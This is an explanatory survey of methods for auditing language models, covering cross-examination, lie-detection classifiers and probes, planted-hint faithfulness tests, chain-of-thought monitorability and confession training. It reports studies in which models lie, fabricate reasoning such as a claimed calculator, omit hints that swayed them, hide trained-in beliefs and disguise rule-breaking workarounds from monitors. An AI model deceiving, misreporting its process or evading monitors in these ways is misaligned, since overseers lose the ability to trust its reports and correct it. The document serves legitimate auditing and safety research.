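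One examination tested a model's claim that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the model answered Hymenaeus, and described Hera as the wife of Zeus and the goddess of marriage. The examiner asked more about Hymenaeus and then rejected the original claim.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on sets of factual questions. On one set, ChatGPT was right 45.6% of the time. A majority vote over three cross-examinations rejected 84% of its wrong claims, and 87% of the rejected claims were wrong. These figures imply that the vote also rejected about 15% of the correct claims, and that roughly 82% of the claims it accepted were right. Asking the model whether it was sure caught only 36% of the wrong claims.

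When the examiner accepted a false claim, the other model had usually given further false answers that supported it. In one case, the false claim was that an octahedron has eight corners. When asked again, the model repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner. The two answers agree with each other because both are true of a cube.

A better question would have been how many faces an octahedron has. The model was likely to know that it has eight, which doesn't fit a shape with eight corners and three edges at each corner. Such a shape has 12 edges, because every edge has two ends. For solids of this kind, corners minus edges plus faces always equals 2, but here the total would be 8 − 12 + 8 = 4, so the examiner would have exposed the error.

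Later researchers have made the procedure more systematic. The system in *Cross-Examiner* (2025) extracts statements from a model's explanation, writes yes-or-no questions whose answers the explanation implies, and flags any answer from the model that differs. A second model can expose errors that the first one repeats, and comparing the two models' answers helps even when the second is weaker, according to *Verify when Uncertain* (2025). Cohen and colleagues measured their procedure's error rates on models from 2023, so an auditor would have to measure them again on a current one.

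### Questions unrelated to the suspected lie

Cross-examination may fail against a model that lies consistently. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) instead asked questions unrelated to the suspected lie. The answers are not logically linked, but a classifier learns which patterns of yes and no tend to follow a lie.

"How to Catch an AI Liar" used 48 fixed questions, including whether it sometimes feels good to lie, whether Venezuela is in Asia, and one in an invented language. Each question was asked directly after the suspicious statement, with the other questions removed from the conversation. The classifier that detects lies was trained using lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5, which was told either to lie or to be truthful. Asking "Did you just lie?" was useless because GPT-3.5 never answered yes after lying.

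The classifier separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly on topics it had not seen, with an AUROC above 0.99. When a model played a role that gave it a motive to lie, such as a salesperson with a faulty product, the AUROC fell to 0.76. When a model agreed with a wrong answer suggested by a user, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

The classifier's output largely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. It could therefore raise a false alarm about a model that had been told to lie but hadn't yet done so, or miss one that had lied once and was then told to be truthful. It also mostly didn't flag honest mistakes, and still gave a low probability of lying when the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones. When the classifier finds no lie, an auditor therefore learns very little about whether the answer is right.

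*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested a version that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers. Among 31 open-weight models instructed to lie, it tended to work better on the more capable ones. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide a behaviour or a belief about the user. On these, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) fell from over 0.8 to about 0.5, the level of chance. This is a serious weakness because an auditor may well be looking for lies that a model learned in training.

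A consistency check might have done better on one of the models. The researchers had trained it to treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form, "allée". An auditor could ask for a dozen such translations in separate sessions. If all of them used feminine forms, the model's denial would be hard to believe.

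### Consistent and still wrong

A model that passes every consistency check may still give false answers that agree with one another. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is absurd, but no bettor can guarantee a profit against it. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would also pass the checks on negations and paraphrases.

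Changing the numbers to make them consistent is also easy. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and its negation 50%, replacing these with 55% and 45% removes the contradiction. But if the event's actual chance is 10%, both figures are still badly wrong. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrects its answers this way. It became more consistent on the checks used for the corrections, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

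*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 that can search the news. Adjusting its forecasts mathematically removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. When a language model without special training made the forecasts consistent, the score got 4.0% worse.

Their own method did better. They trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together, which improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced violations by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. A contradiction is perhaps most useful as a sign that the evidence behind one of the answers needs rechecking.

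*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) lists several studies in which training made models' probabilities more coherent. But if a developer rewards a model for passing particular checks, passing them is weaker evidence that its answers are right. Paleka and colleagues warn of this and suggest having an adversary write new checks that the model is likely to fail.

An auditor can keep some relations secret for the same reason. The auditor should also include at least one question whose answer somebody can look up. If a model's forecast of a company's profits implies a figure for last year's sales, the auditor can check that figure against the published accounts and may find it wrong even when all of the model's answers agree.

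## Asking the model for its reasons

An auditor can also ask the model why it gave an answer. The reply may be a justification, which gives reasons that would support the answer, or a report of what produced the answer. For example, a model may call a shadow on a lung harmless because of its smooth edge. A radiologist can check whether smooth-edged shadows are usually harmless without knowing anything about the model, but confirming that the model relied on the edge requires evidence about the model.

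### Sarkar's objection and a reply to it

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a language model's explanation of its answer only looks like a report of how it produced that answer. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, weights or activations behind the answer. The model has no access to these, so its explanation can't reflect them, even if the user asks for the answer and the explanation together. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. In one of his examples, New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases.

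The argument holds for training data and weights, but it is too strong for activations. When a model explains an answer in the same conversation, its layers read numbers the network computed for earlier tokens, including those of the answer. The model therefore has access to some traces of how it produced the answer, but only experiments can show whether it uses them. The argument also applies better to an explanation written after the answer than to a chain of thought, which comes before the answer and can influence it.

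One reply, which Sarkar largely accepts, is that people usually want a justification anyway. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and an account of the network's activations would only confuse them. Sarkar also points out that people explain their own behaviour without mentioning neurons, and these explanations still serve their purpose.

People's reports of their own reasons can be wrong too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

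That is a fair objection to holding models to a standard that people don't meet, but it gives no reason to believe a model's report, and it doesn't help when the reader can't check the justification. The lawyers needed to know where the cases came from, and a plausible answer was worse for them than no answer.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's circuit-tracing study of Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a small example of an explanation that justifies an answer but misreports how the model reached it. The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59 and traced two paths through the network. One path estimated the sum as roughly 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Combined, they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked how it had reached this answer, the model described adding 6 and 9 to make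 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

An intervention supports the researchers' account of the last-digit path. The same features helped the model predict the year 1995 in a journal citation. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Carrying the one correctly shows that the answer is 95, but someone who took it as a description of how the model got the answer would misjudge where the model is likely to fail. Carrying works for numbers of any length, whereas an estimate and a last digit determine the sum only if the estimate is off by less than 5. The model presumably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to add by a separate process that produced no such explanation.

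An auditor also cannot correct the report by substituting a standard account of how models add. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, that uses circular representations of numbers, much like the clocks in the small network that adds modulo 113. The same module apparently helps the model work out which month comes six months after August.

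A chain of thought can fail as a report in the same way. The Anthropic researchers found that Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 from the square root of 64, as it wrote, but couldn't compute the cosine of 23,423. In one run it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace suggested that it had guessed. In another, the user had proposed a final answer of 4, and the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model worked backwards from 4 and wrote down 0.8 as the cosine so that the last step would give 4.

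### Planting a hint

Tracing is laborious, so most tests of faithfulness use only the model's inputs and outputs. The auditor plants a cue that should not affect the answer and, if it does, checks whether the model's explanation mentions it.

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is D".
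3. If the answer changes to D, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Read the chain of thought and see whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint. A model can score well and still follow bad hints often, because the rate excludes answers that didn't change.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added superficial cues to prompts, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. The models followed the cues but never mentioned them in their written reasons. However, these were not reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement to think at length before answering. Such training might make the written reasoning reflect more accurately how a model reached its answer.

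In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. They planted six types of hint in questions from two standard exams, MMLU and the harder GPQA. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the rates slightly, then stopped helping. A model that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

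Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference, although Richardson and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were sometimes less faithful than smaller ones. The type of hint mattered more than size. The table covers the five types that Young added as text. Young used two methods to judge faithfulness. One relied on a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the other searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

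| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

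The two columns differ most for the professor hint, probably because they measure different things. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the Claude judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that writes "the professor says D, but let me work it out" and then reaches D passes the first test but may fail the second. The second test is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it requires more judgement, and the result can vary a lot with the judge. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 68.3% on one method and 98.9% on the other.

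DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% with Young's Claude judge, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young used blunter hints and different judging criteria, and the model may have changed between the studies. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, so an auditor can't assume it will hold for a new task.

Tests may also overstate how often models acknowledge hints, because most planted hints point to wrong answers. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If a question accidentally gives away the right answer, the model may use it without saying so, and its score will then be a poor measure of its ability.

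Some of the answers in step 3 would have changed without the hint. Young set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness but not always all of it. An auditor can estimate the rest by asking the unhinted question twice and counting how often the answer moves to the wrong option that the hint suggests. If that happens in 1% of runs, and 11% of answers move to that option when the hint is added, then the hint did not cause about one in eleven of the "influenced" answers, and the model's explanation had no influence to report in those cases.

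Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer the user sees. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An auditor who sees only these models' final answers will therefore miss most mentions of the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with different reasoning. If it answers yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", something other than the stated comparison probably decided at least one of the answers. Reasoning models were more faithful than others on these tests, but not entirely faithful.

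### Steps that the model cannot do without

An auditor can also test a chain of thought by changing one of its steps. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing 340 + 68 = 408. The auditor changes 68 to 78, deletes what follows and lets the model continue. If it answers 418, the written step affected the answer. If it still answers 408, it either detected the error or didn't rely on the step.

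In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short Claude models' chains of thought, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them to test whether the answers depended on the stated reasoning. According to the summary in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could often still reach the right answer. The effect of the changes varied greatly between tasks.

The variation makes sense given how these networks work. Within one pass, information moves only upwards from layer to layer. A result computed in the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, which the next pass reads. If each layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers can carry out at most 100 steps in sequence before it writes something. It therefore can't solve a problem that needs 500 steps, each depending on the last, without writing along the way. Writing 1,000 tokens raises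 the limit to about 100,000 steps.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading chains of thought on this limit. It distinguishes the *necessity* to think out loud, when a model can't do the task otherwise, from the *propensity* to do so, when the model could answer directly but writes out its reasoning anyway. The necessity comes from the architecture, whereas further training could remove the propensity.

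This explains why the results on planted hints don't necessarily mean that every chain of thought is unreliable. A model needs no extra steps to copy an answer from a hint, so it can easily leave the hint out of its reasoning, but it would have much more trouble leaving out the middle of a long calculation. Still, even when a model needs to write out steps, only some of its reasoning has to appear in the text. The rest may stay in the activations. The model may also use tokens differently from how a reader would understand them, though Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use them with their ordinary meanings.

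Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model score chains of thought for legibility, meaning that a person can follow them, and coverage, meaning that they contain everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Leading models' chains of thought scored highly on difficult benchmarks. These scores are useful to have before asking an expert to review a chain of thought, but they measure how well the text justifies the answer, not whether it describes how the model reached it. Claude's explanation of a sum, "Add 6 and 9, carry the 1", is legible and complete, but Claude did not add that way.

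### Monitorability in 2025 and 2026

A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs of a particular behaviour, such as cheating on a test. Monitorability is how well this works. A chain of thought that leaves out a lot can still be monitorable if it usually mentions that behaviour.

Korbak and colleagues warned that monitorability could easily be lost. Training that rewards only right answers may let the written reasoning drift away from readable English, and rewarding reasoning for looking good may make it a worse guide to how the model reached its answer. New architectures may let models do more of their thinking without writing it down. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding what to train and release.

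OpenAI has since done the first two. In 2025 its researchers (Guan and colleagues) published a set of tests in which one model does a task and a monitor answers a question about how the model did it. Some tests plant a cue, as above. In others, the monitor has to identify which method the model used on a problem that only certain methods can solve, or judge whether a piece of code cheats. The score, called g-mean², combines the share of positive cases that the monitor catches with the share of negative cases that it clears. If the score is the product of the two, as its name implies, a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% gets 0.72, one that flags everything gets zero, and one that flips a coin gets about 0.25.

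Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final output, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. This is consistent with the Anthropic finding about length, because that study compared chains of thought that admitted a hint with those that didn't, while OpenAI varied how much reasoning the model did. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran the same tests on two Google models and found similar monitorability in both, even though one wrote shorter chains of thought.

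The results for OpenAI's own newest model were worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with no instruction to hide anything, Astra's chains of thought were less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. The main cause was that Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were more often empty or nearly so, and they often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, the gap narrowed as the chains got longer, and in several tests it largely closed.

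The gap didn't close in two tests. One, "Patient Opinion", used health questions. The planted material shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. This is the failure that matters most in a medical audit, because the reason might satisfy a doctor even though something else changed the answer. Oddly, Astra's *final answers* in this test cited the planted material more often than Sol's did. In Young's models, the admissions were mostly in the chain of thought and not in the answer, so an auditor should read both wherever possible.

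Astra's wording was also less direct than Sol's. In a set of coding tasks that could be completed only by breaking a rule, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described its own as a way round the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but a monitor looking for an admission could still miss the rule-breaking.

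Looped Transformers, which Astra uses according to Fortune (2026), add to the concern because they pass a token through the same layers several times. On the count above, three loops through 100 layers would allow 300 steps before the model had to write anything. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry-wide standard.

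OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading the chain of thought. For an auditor outside the company, a high-effort setting that produces a longer chain of thought may be worth its cost. The auditor should treat an empty or very short chain of thought as missing evidence rather than as evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Tests of introspection

Researchers have begun to test directly whether a model can report anything about its own computation, which remains an open question. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of their reply to a prompt. They then trained a different model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. If the first model's predictions relied only on information available from its outputs, the second model should be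 equally accurate. But Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly about 49% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly about 32% of the time. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a longer text.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, and almost never reported an injected thought when nothing had been added. Because false reports were so rare, the successes are hard to dismiss as guesses, but the detection rate is too low for the method to be much use in an audit.

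In another experiment from that paper, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations before the reply, the model answered that it had meant to write the word and gave a reason. Its answer about intent therefore depended on its activations, but the reason was made up.

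Models may be able to report on some of their activations but not others. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a "J-space", a part of the activity in the intermediate layers whose contents the model can report. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities between the J-space and the brain's "global workspace", which in their theory holds whatever a person is consciously aware of. If the finding holds up, a model might be able to report which diagnosis it is considering but not how it recognised the shadow, just as people can name a face without knowing how they recognised it.

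### Training a model to admit faults

Developers can also reward models for admitting what they did wrong. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (OpenAI, 2025) tested this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After giving its answer, the model wrote a separate "confession" that listed its instructions and stated whether it had followed each one. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and nothing in it could lower the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated on a coding task would lose no reward by admitting it.

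On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure can't be compared directly with those for planted hints, because it is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it confessed in 78% of those. If it misbehaved in only 6%, it confessed in about 27% of them. An auditor who receives such a figure should ask how often the model misbehaved and how often it then confessed.

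A model can also confess only to faults that its computation registers as faults. The researchers attributed many of the missing confessions to mistakes that the model did not detect. The method is therefore better suited to shortcuts and broken instructions than to wrong answers that the model gives every time. Training can also work against confession. The models in *Did you lie?*, for example, had learned to hide a belief or behaviour.

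### What an auditor can do with the reasons

It is safest to treat a model's reasons as a list of claims to check. An election forecast may cite three polls, a rule about incumbents and the state of the economy. Without having to trust the model, the auditor can look up the polls, test the rule against past elections, and ask how much the forecast should change if one of them turns out to be wrong. It helps to ask for the strongest reasons against the answer too, which Sarkar also recommends, because a model that has just given an answer tends to defend it.

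A model's admission that a cue swayed its answer is much stronger evidence about its process than a failure to mention the cue. An admission such as "I chose D because the professor did" is probably true, since there is little to gain by making it up. Suppose a cue sways a third of a model's answers, and the model never admits to a cue that didn't sway it. If it admits to 70% of the cues that did, there is still a 13% chance that the cue swayed an answer when the chain of thought doesn't mention it. At the 25% rate the Anthropic study found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the chance is 27%, not much lower than the 33% the auditor started with.

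The auditor can test a stated reason by treating it as a prediction about the model. If a smooth edge led the model to its reading of a scan, then roughening that edge in the image should change the reading. As with consistency checks, the auditor should run this test in a new session, where the model can't see the reason it gave before. The auditor can also ask the developer whether training ever scored the chain of thought. If it did, a reassuring chain of thought may be partly a result of that scoring.

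## Reading the model's internal states

A model's stated reasons can leave out what produced its answer, so an auditor with access to the model's activations may want to examine them instead. For example, if training has taught a model to reassure patients, its activations might still contain a more worrying reading of a scan than the one it writes down. The auditor has to find that reading among thousands of numbers without knowing the correct reading.

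### Two reporters that pass the same training

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows it. To predict that video, the system must somehow represent the tampering. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses but doesn't report.

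One possible remedy is to train a second part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But people can supply reliable answers only for cases they fully understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would get all of those right. A *direct translator* answers from the predictor's own representation of the room, while a *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contains no such cases.

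Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in this training rules out the human simulator. If the people who label the data ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. The same applies to a model trained on scans that radiologists can read. The two reporters would disagree only on scans that mislead radiologists, which are the ones an auditor most needs help with.

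### How a probe turns activations into a verdict

A probe is a much simpler kind of reporter. Most probes multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability.

1. Collect statements that people know to be true or false.
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activations x at one layer, often at the last token.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that make σ(w·x + b) close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
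4. Test the probe on topics that it was not trained on.
5. Use answers known to be honest to choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is zero. A statement that produces the activations (1.2, 0.3) gets a total of 2.1, which converts to a probability of 0.89. A statement that produces (0.2, 1.5) gets a total of −1.1, which converts to 0.25. Real layers have thousands of activations, and the probe weighs them all because a network may spread one concept across many of them.

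A mistake in setting the threshold at which a probe flags an answer can make the probe look much better than it is. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a fault in the published threshold code, and after they corrected it the probe caught 73.2%. If 100 of 10,000 answers are lies and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the corrected probe would flag about 73 lies and 99 honest answers, so only about 42% of its flags would be right.

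A probe trained on labelled statements also has the problem of the two reporters. Among familiar facts, the true statements are also the ones educated people believe, so the probe could be tracking either truth or educated belief.

### Finding truth from consistency alone

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They reasoned that truth has a structure few other features share, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, completes each question in two ways, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so the method removes its effect by subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version,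 and doing the same for "No".

A probe then gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, because otherwise a probe could assign 0.5 to everything. The table shows the loss calculation for a single statement and its negation.

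| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.8125 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The method answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the second row the average is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, so the answer is yes. The last two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy for whichever end did better, which requires some known answers.

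"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested its method, a probe trained without labels, on six models and ten sets of questions. One model had already trained on most of these sets. On the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

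Another test is more relevant to an audit. The researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to lead the model into answering wrongly too. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on its activations rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is encouraging, but the misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models, so the result depends largely on UnifiedQA.

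### Many features pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many features besides truth minimize this loss. A probe can do so by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the number is even, and the reverse if it is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero.

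The theorem doesn't show that a simple probe could compute such a property from the activations, or that training would find that probe. The researchers tested this in practice on activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

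They then replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict what Alice thought of each film. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude to companies but not her opinion of each example. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion.

Alice's opinions are a small-scale version of the human simulator. They are as consistent as the truth, because she doesn't think a film is both good and bad. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a standard statistical method, which looks for the direction in which the activations vary most, gave much the same results without using the consistency loss. Contrast-consistent search therefore seems to find whatever is most prominent in the activations once the effect of the last word is removed, which may be truth, but the auditor can't assume it is.

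### Training a model on its own most coherent labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also avoid outside labels, but they work with the model's predictions instead of its activations. They look for a way of labelling a whole set of statements true or false that makes each label easy for the model to predict from the others. They score a set of labels by

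U = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α is usually between 20 and 50. A contradiction might be two different answers to one problem that are both labelled correct. Counting contradictions helps prevent the trivial solution of giving every statement the same label. The search goes as follows.

1. Give about eight statements random labels.
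2. Pick another statement and give it the label that the model finds likeliest, given the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, relabel the conflicting statements in the consistent way that scores highest.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

Accepting some changes for the worse lets the search recover from bad early labels. With the paper's settings, the search has an 82% chance of accepting a fall of 2 at the first step, but only about an 18% chance at the two-thousandth. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the final labels. The table compares the resulting accuracy for Llama 3 models with that of fine-tuning on external labels and of contrast-consistent search.

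| Task | Coherent labels | Outside labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not given |

The last task is the most interesting for an auditor because people were right only about 60% of the time and so could not have supplied good labels. The method drew out of the model an ability that its human judges lacked. But when Wen and colleagues privately decided that poems mentioning the sun were better and asked the model to pick the better poem, the method did no better than chance. Nothing in the model's concept of a good poem pointed to that rule.

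*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that such methods succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that generated the data. That condition is plausible for school mathematics, but for an unsolved problem, whether it holds is much of what the auditor is trying to find out.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods of this kind under less favourable conditions. It replaced Wen's search with a stand-in that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels, and it used no fine-tuning. Its results therefore apply more to the general approach than to Wen's exact method.

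When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation, which is presumably less prominent to the model, lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points. When the task was to identify factually correct political claims, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods' confidence was also about as high on questions of political values, which have no right answers, as on arithmetic.

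Canavan and colleagues also tried the reporter's original strategy of training on easy cases. They trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious computer commands. On Llama 3.1 70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, while methods trained on unlabelled commands, almost all of them safe, reached at most 0.75. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained the same way reached only 0.67. Training on easy cases can therefore work, but an auditor without known answers to harder cases could not tell which result to expect.

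### Testing detectors on models trained to lie

Detecting a model's lies is easier than finding the truth about the world, because a detector only has to identify when a model contradicts what its own computation represents as true. Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, is a collection of lies and honest replies for testing such detectors. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe several of its settings. In one, the system prompt tells a model to deceive the user about a fact the model otherwise gets right. In another, a user states a harmful purpose, and the model denies knowing something it knows. In a third, the model claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

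Existing detectors scored close to chance in many settings, and did especially badly where a reader could not spot the lie from the transcript alone. Either the detectors or the test could be at fault. Some of the models had learned to lie through fine-tuning, and a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may no longer represent it as blue. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide things, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

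Their own 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, are clearer cases because the hidden belief appears in the chain of thought and the answer contradicts it. The researchers also built a new probe, which adds the question "Did you lie?" and reads the activations at the model's yes or no. Its balanced accuracy on these models was 0.65, compared with about 0.5 for an older probe. A language model given the chain of thought scored 0.82, but this was partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs were visible there.

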